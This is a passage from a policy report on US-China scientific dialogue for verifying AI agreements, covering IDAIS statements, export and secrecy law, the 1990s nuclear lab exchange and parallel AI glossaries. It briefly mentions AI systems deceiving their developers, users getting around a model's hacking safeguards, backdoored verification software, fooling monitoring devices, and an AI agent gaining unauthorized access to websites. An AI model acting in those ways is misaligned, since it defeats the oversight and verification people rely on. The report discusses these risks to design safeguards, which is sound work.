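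The US National Academy of Sciences created a Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. The committee began meeting regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy in 1981, and started meeting with a group of Chinese arms-control scientists in 1988. Its members included scientists, former officials and retired military officers, and many served for years. The meetings were private, and participants did not have to produce a joint statement each time.

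An academy has more standing than most private foundations, and it can invite an institution of similar rank on the other side. The Soviet Academy was not an exact counterpart, because it was a state body, but each government knew whom it was dealing with. Pugwash is a better model for finding out which questions to ask, but academies are the better model for the specimen mandate, which gives a small group twelve months to answer one question.

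### The AI channels that exist

Unofficial talks on AI between China and the West are fairly common. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, which counted twelve such dialogues. But none of the best-documented dialogues combines regular meetings, Chinese and American members, and a technical focus on verification.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one of the longest-lasting dialogues, which concentrates on AI and international security. Their experts and former officials held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, or about two a year, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At that pace, the group in the specimen mandate would meet only two or three times before its final report.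 Each side has published project reports and three reports on terminology. Sun, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, lists verification among the difficulties in talks on AI and nuclear weapons, and recommends exploring less sensitive areas as far as possible.

The group that met in Thailand came closer to discussing verification. Its members played through a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills another country's pilot by mistake. They realized that the other country would not believe it was a mistake unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on testing and transparency. The group then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. Former officials and military officers can evidently get into technical detail when they have to work through a concrete case.

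IDAIS has held five meetings, each of which ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Shared understanding of the risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
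| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) shows that the signatories at Ditchley Park wanted governments to monitor large data centers and require independent audits of developers. They did not discuss how one state could check another. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in Beijing they proposed a limited international check, under which a country would keep its access to world markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met global standards.

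The Venice signatories went furthest, wanting researchers to develop methods that let a state check a developer's test results without exposing secrets. In time, states might use the same methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories also wanted international teams to build these methods and try to break them. In Shanghai, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

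In London they returned to dangers within each country. They expected criminals and terrorists with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), "verification" refers only to checking users' identities and proving that software is correct. The change of subject made sense if the forecast was right, but a series that takes up a different danger at each meeting cannot also do sustained engineering on any of them.

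IDAIS's membership also changes. Between 19 and 32 people signed each of the first four statements, and only six signed all four: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Others have included staff of Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, and in 2025 two experts from an institute under China's industry ministry. IDAIS could help conveners choose members and introduce them to officials, even if it is not the right group for the work.

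Unlike the other channels, the Berkeley workshop focused on how to verify AI agreements. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits met for two days. They largely agreed on a first system to build, in which a data center's operator declares its computations and a verifier checks them with devices outside the chips. They planned to publish the design but were still discussing when and how to involve Chinese researchers. The longer they wait, the more the Chinese side will be reviewing an American design instead of helping to create one.

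### The UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries and ended without a negotiated outcome document, according to ICAAD, a human rights organization. The meeting's Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said in closing that the world now had principles for AI but lacked practical ways to carry them out.

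The UN had prepared for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Participants had not been asked to work through the design of a monitoring device, and with such different priorities they could hardly have done so in two days.

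Even a less crowded UN forum would face American resistance. The US sent only working-level officials to Geneva. At an earlier AI summit in India, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. He would find it harder to object to a few scientists studying a question his own government had approved.

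The UN process may produce more later. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the first two dialogues, starting with a global framework for evaluating the most advanced models. If governments take that up, they will need a source of technical findings.

### Can participants from one-party states speak independently?

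Critics of talks with China argue that a Chinese scientist cannot contradict the government in front of foreigners, so foreign participants are really negotiating with the state. Some evidence supports them, such as the 1958 test-ban talks, where the Soviet experts apparently had to wait for instructions. China's main AI safety association also has government backing, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes primarily to a wish to take part in global discussions.

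The American side is not fully independent either. Its former officials report to the Pentagon, and its company scientists have employers with billions of dollars at stake. An American participant in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on his group. He did not mind, because intelligence reports would get the American arguments to Beijing faster. Participants who cannot depart from an official position can still be useful for carrying messages, provided everyone knows that is their role.

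Chinese experts can also discuss more than the objection suggests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a joint scientific project, with independent checks that do not expose trade secrets. Dong works at the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at China's 2025 World AI Conference that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. These examples do not prove that either speaker could have criticized official policy, but they suggest that the subjects a verification group would need to cover are open for discussion.

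How much a participant's independence matters depends on what they claim. If a Chinese engineer demonstrates that an operator can fool a monitoring device, American engineers can repeat the attack, so it doesn't matter who sent her. But if she says that Beijing would never accept inspectors, her colleagues cannot tell whether this is her own view or a bargaining position.

A participant from either country might know a way to cheat and keep it secret because their government hopes to use it. The group can reduce this risk by having each side try to defeat the verification methods the other proposes, and by inviting outside specialists to do the same. It cannot eliminate the risk, so it should never treat a failure to find a way to cheat as proof that none exists.

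### Who gets left out

A dialogue among a dozen experts from two countries would exclude nearly everyone whom an AI agreement might affect. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" usually means not inviting companies or civil society, even though private companies, with help from universities, invented modern AI.

ICAAD makes the case for including civil society with examples of governments that failed to correct themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. Internal lawyers advised in 2014 that the scheme did not comply with the law, but it ran from 2015 until 2019 and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. A challenge by Victoria Legal Aid ended the scheme. ICAAD has an interest in the argument because it is asking funders to support groups like itself, but the example is a good one. Officials and engineers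 may likewise overlook that a government could use treaty verification equipment to watch its own citizens.

Excluding other countries also creates technical problems. A single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, and American or Chinese developers can rent data centers abroad. A method that works only in the United States and China would leave chip production in Taiwan and data centers in other countries unchecked. Sun denies that US-China cooperation is meant to create a "G2" in which the two countries decide for everyone, and argues that no framework can work without them. But the need to include both countries does not justify excluding others.

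The practical argument for a small group is that a large one could not do the work. People outside the group can still help choose the question and check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work this way. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, while independent experts had full discretion over the content. A similar panel could review a verification group's drafts and include members from civil society and from countries that make chips or host large data centers.

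The panel would have little influence if the two governments had already fixed the question. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments before official AI talks, as it did for a new US-China trade board. Both governments could publish a draft mandate for comment and later release any findings they can make public. They could also collect views through the UN dialogue, which accepts written submissions through a portal before each session and next meets in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027.

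## Clearing the legal and security obstacles

A mandate defines what the members of a group may study, but it does not by itself make their conversations legal. Each member must still comply with export rules, visa conditions, secrecy laws and their employer's policies. A scientist who misjudges one of these can lose their job or face prosecution.

### What counts as an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, a person can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an American engineer explains controlled, unpublished technology to a Chinese visitor in a California office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. It can happen in conversation, in writing, or when a visitor learns something by looking at equipment, so letting an inspector look inside an open server might count. The engineer breaks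 the law only if the technology requires a license for the visitor's country and she does not have one. Whether it requires a license depends on long technical lists that change often.

Two exemptions cover most academic work. The regulations do not apply to published information, which includes anything people can freely download or hear at a meeting open to the interested public. They also do not apply to the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend and are free to publish.

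Neither exemption fits a government-approved dialogue perfectly. Speaking at a closed meeting does not make new material public. The fundamental research exemption covers what researchers find, but not controlled technology that a company gives them to work with. Researchers can also lose the exemption if they let a government block publication, at least until the government releases the paper. Ministries will probably want to close the meetings and review the papers, and both make it harder for members to rely on the exemptions.

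### Two American decisions in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released that week. The order covered foreigners "inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company statement quoted in Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department.

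Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding, but it shut off both models for every customer instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. The order was the first known use by the United States of export controls against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

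A joint test that relied on either model would have stopped that evening. Holding it in the United States would not have helped, and British or Canadian members would have lost access along with the Chinese ones. A group can avoid most of this risk by testing its methods on models that anyone can download. If it needs a company's restricted model, it should get a license that names the model and the people who will use it, and have another model ready in case the government withdraws permission.

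The second decision, on computing power, came on November 16, when the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced American chips they cannot freely buy. The department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

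Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of a chip's computing power. The limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, and it can affect chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

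The rule does not restrict conversations, but even a small trial of a monitoring method, which might need only a few dozen chips, could exceed the limit. Suppose a data center already rents the equivalent of 740 H100s to a Chinese company whose engineers join a trial that uses 64 more. The total would be 804, so the data center would need a license. An American partner might not avoid this by renting the chips itself, because the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

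The rule also complicates the choice of a neutral venue. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. A group that wanted to test equipment in Singapore would find it simpler to borrow time on chips already there.

Universities should ask the Commerce Department how the rule applies to them. Most of the law firms' summaries refer to companies in restricted countries, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities", which could include a Chinese university.

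The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also spoken for Washington on its AI talks with Beijing, so his department might be the one to encourage a joint study. Researchers would still need licenses from Commerce. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times. They may be reluctant to approve a project that depends on American permission.

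### Visas, employers and Chinese law

Visa problems can stop a meeting even when everything on the agenda is legal. US security checks on scientists in sensitive fields can take weeks or months, and a 2020 presidential proclamation suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Either could easily keep a Chinese chip engineer from attending.

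Americans who travel to China have a different worry, which is China's Counter-Espionage Law. In 2023 China widened the law to cover documents and data related to national security, a term it does not define closely. A foreigner who takes technical notes on Chinese data centers might seem to fall under the law.

Employers add their own requirements. Universities often ask researchers to consider whether their work could be misused and whether a foreign partner has military links, and to check names against sanctions lists, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). AI companies may fear that employees will reveal what the company has achieved internally, as Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

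Chinese members face at least as much uncertainty. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not classified but could cause harm if leaked. When it is unclear whether something is a state secret, the secrecy authorities decide.

China's data laws require a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation, provided it includes no important data or personal information. Measurements from a test machine at a university would probably qualify, but records of a commercial data center's power use might not.

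### The nuclear laboratory exchange

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had to work within similar limits in the 1990s. Their exchange grew out of personal contacts that began in the late 1970s. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made many of the introductions. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes these contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

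In May 1994 Yang advised Hecker to come either as a scientist and deal directly with China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, or as an official and deal with the defense authorities in Beijing, with "no mixing". The laboratory had good reason to keep the two apart, because its director could approve visits by foreign scientists himself but needed permission from his superiors if foreign officials were involved.

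In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, to establish scientific contacts with their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), an account by one of the program's American managers, describes the resulting exchange as unofficial but closely supervised. Government officials stayed out of the meetings, but a group from six US agencies reviewed the work, and a Chinese military commission gave final approval. Both countries contributed to the projects, and the Americans sent no money to China.

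Hecker wanted to start with basic science because he considered it the best way to build trust, but the State Department limited the first projects to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. The scientists worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban, and export controls. When the Americans held a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, 18 scientists from the weapons laboratory traveled 28 hours to attend.

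In 1996 the Americans proposed that they and Chinese scientists jointly study seismic signals from mining, which would help monitors tell mining apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had conducted China's nuclear tests refused because it worried that the data would help outsiders calculate the size of past explosions.

This was a reasonable fear, because the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site in the early 1980s and given them to the laboratory, where scientists wanted to know how the ground at the site would affect seismic signals. Data that seem harmless can reveal a secret when the other side combines them with something it already has. An AI group would face the same problem with records of a data center's power use.

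The largest project was a week-long demonstration in the summer of 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center near Beijing. Hecker dates it to June, though Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it in July. The scientists used a vault-like room containing nuclear material to show Chinese officials and managers how to combine sensors, alarms, measuring instruments and accounting software into one system.

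The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided the sensors, the alarm display and the software. The two sides had prepared through workshops in 1997 and 1998, and scientists had visited each other's laboratories to work out the technical specifications together. The Americans had also drafted a glossary for the Chinese to review.

In 1998, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October, the committee extended its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead.

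The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March 1999 The New York Times reported a theft from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the lab. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologized to him, but Hecker considers his security violations egregious.

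The exchange ended. Congress and American agencies discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In late 2003 an American official wrote to propose resuming the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who led China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would have agreed to call it legal, but not beneficial.

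American laboratories later worked with Chinese civilian institutes and helped secure radioactive material near the sites of the 2008 Olympics, but their connection with the weapons laboratory never recovered. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for a return to laboratory exchanges, starting with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

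### Does dialogue leak technology?

Opponents of scientific dialogue with China can point to this history. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified information on American warheads through espionage, and that this had probably accelerated parts of its weapons program. China was also behind in most areas of science, so it had more to gain from contact. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that cooperation would let China improve its basic science at lower cost. If American AI companies are ahead, China could also gain more than the United States from a dialogue on AI.

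The evidence against the exchange itself is much weaker. The informant came forward in 1995 and the joint workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of his information. Information could still have leaked during the earlier visits, but Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) also defends the program and describes elaborate controls that were in place from the start. Livermore and Hecker had both taken part in the exchange and had reason to defend it. The Jeremiah panel accepted that the espionage was real but still urged the government to assess the possible value of scientific contacts for nuclear safety and nonproliferation.

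Americans learned a lot from these contacts too. Hecker writes that his October 1994 visit gave the United States far more insight into China's weapons establishment than it had ever received. Three of the five Americans who visited the Chinese test site in 1990 had links to intelligence analysis. Either side could have accused the other's scientists of spying.

A dialogue among twelve verification researchers would also add little to the knowledge already passing between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017.

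These replies do not eliminate the risk. Someone who attends a meeting abroad may become a target for hackers or recruiters, a danger that Guest and Williams do not analyze. Members can report suspicious approaches and travel with laptops that contain nothing sensitive. They will be better protected if the group chooses topics of little use to a thief.

### Sorting topics by sensitivity

Guest and Williams sort topics by two kinds of harm. A discussion might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems that are better at causing damage, or that have both civilian and military uses. It might also reveal how advanced a country's systems are when its government wants to keep this secret. They consider a topic low-risk if participants can discuss it usefully without nonpublic information about technical details or capabilities.

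Some safety research carries the first risk. For example, training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful to a rival.

People can reveal a country's capabilities by accident. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing its models for a particular hacking skill, listeners may guess that the newest model has it. A sudden increase in safety precautions could give the same impression. Guest and Williams also warn against sharing details that would help someone get around a protective measure, such as how a company secures its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned).

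Bucknall, Harack, Trager and their colleagues consider four risks of joint research: it might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They compare four areas of research and conclude that rivals can work together more easily on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model evaluations.

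Verification is well suited to such dialogue because it usually confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. For example, a method for proving how much computation a training run used probably does not help anyone build a better model. Researchers can also restrict what a method reveals. The paper's example is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

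Some verification work does carry security risks. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a verification mechanism for it. Inspectors who count processors may also see how a data center is secured. A partner who helps write verification software could hide a backdoor that their government could later use to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They rank research areas by safety and do not assess the benefits of each.

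The table applies these criteria, together with the export and secrecy rules, to five items that a group might discuss under the specimen mandate. Members can discuss open items freely, and conditional items once a specific safeguard is in place. Barred items stay off the agenda.

| Agenda item | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bilingual glossary and compare published ways of matching a released model to a tested one | Open | The material is already public and reveals nothing about either country's unreleased models. |
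| Try to defeat open-source verification software on a small model that anyone can download | Open | Both sides can already obtain the software and the model. Publishing the code and the results makes a hidden backdoor easier to find. |
| Test monitoring equipment on advanced chips in a third country | Conditional | The chips may need a license, and measurements could reveal details of their design. The group should run only agreed test programs and have officials approve the equipment and data first. |
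| Explain how companies record which version of a model they tested | Conditional | Real records could reveal how a company builds its models. Employers should consent in writing, and members should use invented records. |
| Describe how a particular data center protects its model weights | Barred | The details would help a thief, and the group can study verification without them. |

The categories can change during the work. If members find a way to defeat software that data centers use, they should tell the operators before publishing it. The conveners should also review combinations of data, because two sets of measurements that are harmless separately can together reveal a chip's design.

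A list of only safe topics might not keep the best people interested. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the Chinese laboratory's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear security and related subjects. The laboratory was much more interested in basic science. An AI group limited to glossaries and published papers could likewise lose its best engineers, so the two conditional items are probably worth the paperwork.

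### What governments can put in writing

A license from the Commerce Department gives the strongest protection against charges of export violations. It can allow named people to share specified technology for the length of the mandate. If the work does not need a license, the department can confirm this in writing, which may be enough to satisfy a university's lawyers. Chinese authorities could similarly confirm that listed data are neither state secrets nor important data.

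Written guidance can cover the ordinary questions that a license does not. It should list, in both languages, which topics are open, conditional or barred, and name an official whom members can call during a meeting. The guidance might not bind a prosecutor, but a member who followed it would have a much better defense.

The governments could also clear papers before the members exchange them. Members cannot work if reviews take months, so each government should promise an answer within a fixed time, such as ten working days. American reviewers should look only for classified information and technology that needs a license. Members should not assume that the exemption for fundamental research covers a paper until the reviewers release it.

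Consular officials will rarely guarantee a visa, but they can promise to decide by a certain date and issue visas that last for the whole mandate. Each host government should also promise in writing not to detain or prosecute visitors for work that the mandate permits.

The United States and China have agreed on some research safeguards before. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that when the two countries renewed their science and technology agreement in late 2024, they narrowed its scope and updated its terms on research safeguards, data management and intellectual property. The fields CGTN lists include public health, environmental science and disaster prevention, but not AI, so a verification group would probably need its own documents.

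Before the first meeting, both governments should also sign a statement that the work is legal and serves their national interests. General Qian asked for something similar after the nuclear exchange collapsed, when it was too late for American officials to agree. The two governments should keep a record of what members disclosed and learned, and brief legislators from the start. In 1998 Prindle wrote that the exchange needed more ways to share its findings with American arms control experts. A fuller record would have given the exchange's defenders more evidence to show Congress, though it might not have saved the exchange.

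## Agreeing on terms and on the question to be answered

Researchers who have permission to talk may still use the same word for different things. American and Chinese nuclear scientists had this problem during nearly 20 years of meetings between the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee and its Chinese counterpart. They had interpreters and bilingual members, and many of them knew each other well, but the two sides often understood a term differently even when it was translated accurately.

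### The nuclear glossary

In April 2006 the two groups concluded that they could write a glossary together. The Chinese scientists drafted the first list of terms. Teams from both countries exchanged drafts by email, met in September 2006 and March 2007, and sent the text to reviewers before agreeing on a final version in November 2007. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. According to the National Academies, the teams had planned to define only about 100 of them.

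Most terms only needed translating. Others had a single meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both. The most difficult terms had several meanings within one language, for example because soldiers and diplomats used the same phrase differently. For many of these, the teams agreed on one translation and listed the different meanings. Where possible, they borrowed definitions from existing texts and preferred international documents to national ones, which probably avoided some arguments about whose wording to use.

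The US Energy Department paid for the American work. The head of the Chinese team came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons laboratory whose exchange with American laboratories had collapsed in 1999. Hu Side, the laboratory's former head, was also on the team, and Qian Shaojun supervised the Chinese review. The academies had brought people from the weapons laboratory back into joint work with Americans, on a subject that put no secrets at risk. The project later led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom presented to a nuclear treaty conference in 2015.

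The scientists took 19 months, which is longer than the specimen mandate lasts. A verification group should therefore define only the words it needs for its own question.

### Two AI glossaries

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue used a different method. They noticed early on that they needed shared definitions to understand each other's views precisely, according to Brookings (2025), but each side wrote its own definitions instead of negotiating a common text. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

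The American experts published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024. The Chinese version, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), came from the Tsinghua center (CISS). Fourteen people wrote it, including two professors from China's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Both texts have 26 main entries under nearly identical headings.

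At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They later added "loss of control", which brought each side's total to 36. The Chinese experts explained in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of that term.

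Neither side published a list of disputed terms, but a reader can find the differences by comparing the two texts.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | No single definition. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people cannot predict. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control. |
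| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. Developers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it. | Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. |
| Cluster or swarm | Robots that coordinate their actions | AI computing units under unified control, or many simple individuals that cooperate |
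| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can clearly understand how a system works and decides, but this must not harm national interests. |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. | A system stops following set rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. |

A drone that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator can call it back. But because the operator can stop it, the drone lacks at least one feature of an unacceptable weapon in the Chinese text. If two governments banned "autonomous weapons" without defining the term, they could disagree about whether the ban covered this drone.

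The definitions also determine what evidence an inspector needs. To check human control in the Chinese sense, she could look for a record of each confirmation. To check it in the American sense, she would also need test reports, training records and some way to judge what the operator knew. The Chinese experts add that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase and not an official military term. The presidents' unwritten promise about military decisions doesn't settle which definition applies or what evidence is required.

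The entry on clusters could easily mislead a verification group. An American who had read only the American glossary would think of drones, while a Chinese colleague might mean a room full of AI servers. "Transparency" is riskier still, because the Chinese definition contains an exception for national interests. A group that promised transparency would still have to argue about secrets at the first inspection.

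Even people who share a language can mean different things by "loss of control." *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for the sudden escape of a powerful system from a laboratory, and others for a gradual process in which humanity loses its influence. If a model ignores its instructions but its operators can still shut it down, control has failed in one of the Chinese senses but probably not in the American one.

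Parallel glossaries are quicker to write than a joint one, and they show disagreements that a compromise text might hide. They are enough for a discussion, but they don't resolve the disagreements, and two states that want to check compliance with the same rule need shared definitions. Neither the American glossary nor the Chinese text of 2024 has an entry for "verification", "compute" or "training run", so a verification group would have to write those definitions itself.

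### Liu Chong's proposal

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said in September 2026 that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. China's foreign ministry kept the old term in its announcement and said only that it respected the American wording. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If a government asks an engineer to study "super intelligence", the engineer could reasonably wonder whether the term means today's models or systems that nobody has built.

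Liu Chong addressed this kind of confusion just after the September summit. He directs a center on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on September 30, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu wanted the two countries to start with risk terms and standards that governments, companies and researchers could all understand. They would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy.

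He gave three examples of what the countries should settle: how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which model behavior counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training. The first two are partly matters of definition, but the third is a rule about what companies must do, so a government that agreed to it as a definition would also be accepting a limit on training.

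Liu also argued against abstract "red lines", because AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, and preferred responses that change with the risk. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center had argued in May that mutually acceptable red lines would be essential, at least for AI in nuclear command systems, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Liu's examples need boundaries too, since a developer must know when to stop. The two positions are compatible if the countries write down a measurable limit and a date to review it.

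Americans may distrust the proposal because Liu also wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, and because CICIR has ties to an intelligence ministry. Those ties may also lead officials to listen to him. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. The nuclear scientists avoided that problem by letting the Chinese side write the first list.

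The US and Chinese governments would have to agree on a threshold for what counts as an AI incident before their new incident channel could work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that governments should probably notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website and did no damage would be an incident for Triolo but probably not for Chan.

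### Writing the problem statement

Besides clear definitions, researchers need to know what would count as an answer. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the general requirement that states be able to catch violators quickly and reliably, without revealing more secrets or spending more money than they can accept. A problem statement puts this requirement in terms that engineers can test.

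The question in the specimen mandate is how foreign experts could confirm that a released model is the one that passed a safety test. The group might begin with a single data center that serves the model to customers. The operator divides the data center's work into short segments and logs which model was used for each. The figures below are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim to check | Last month this data center used only the tested model for the 10,000 segments in its log. |
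| Who checks whom | Chinese experts check an American data center and American experts check a Chinese one, under the same rules. |
| What must stay secret | The model's weights, the customers' requests and the design of the chips |
| Smallest violation that matters | 50 false segments |
| Time allowed | 30 days after the end of the month |
| Missed violations | The check misses a violation of that size at most 5% of the time. |
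| False alarms | The check raises an alarm for at most 5% of honest logs. |

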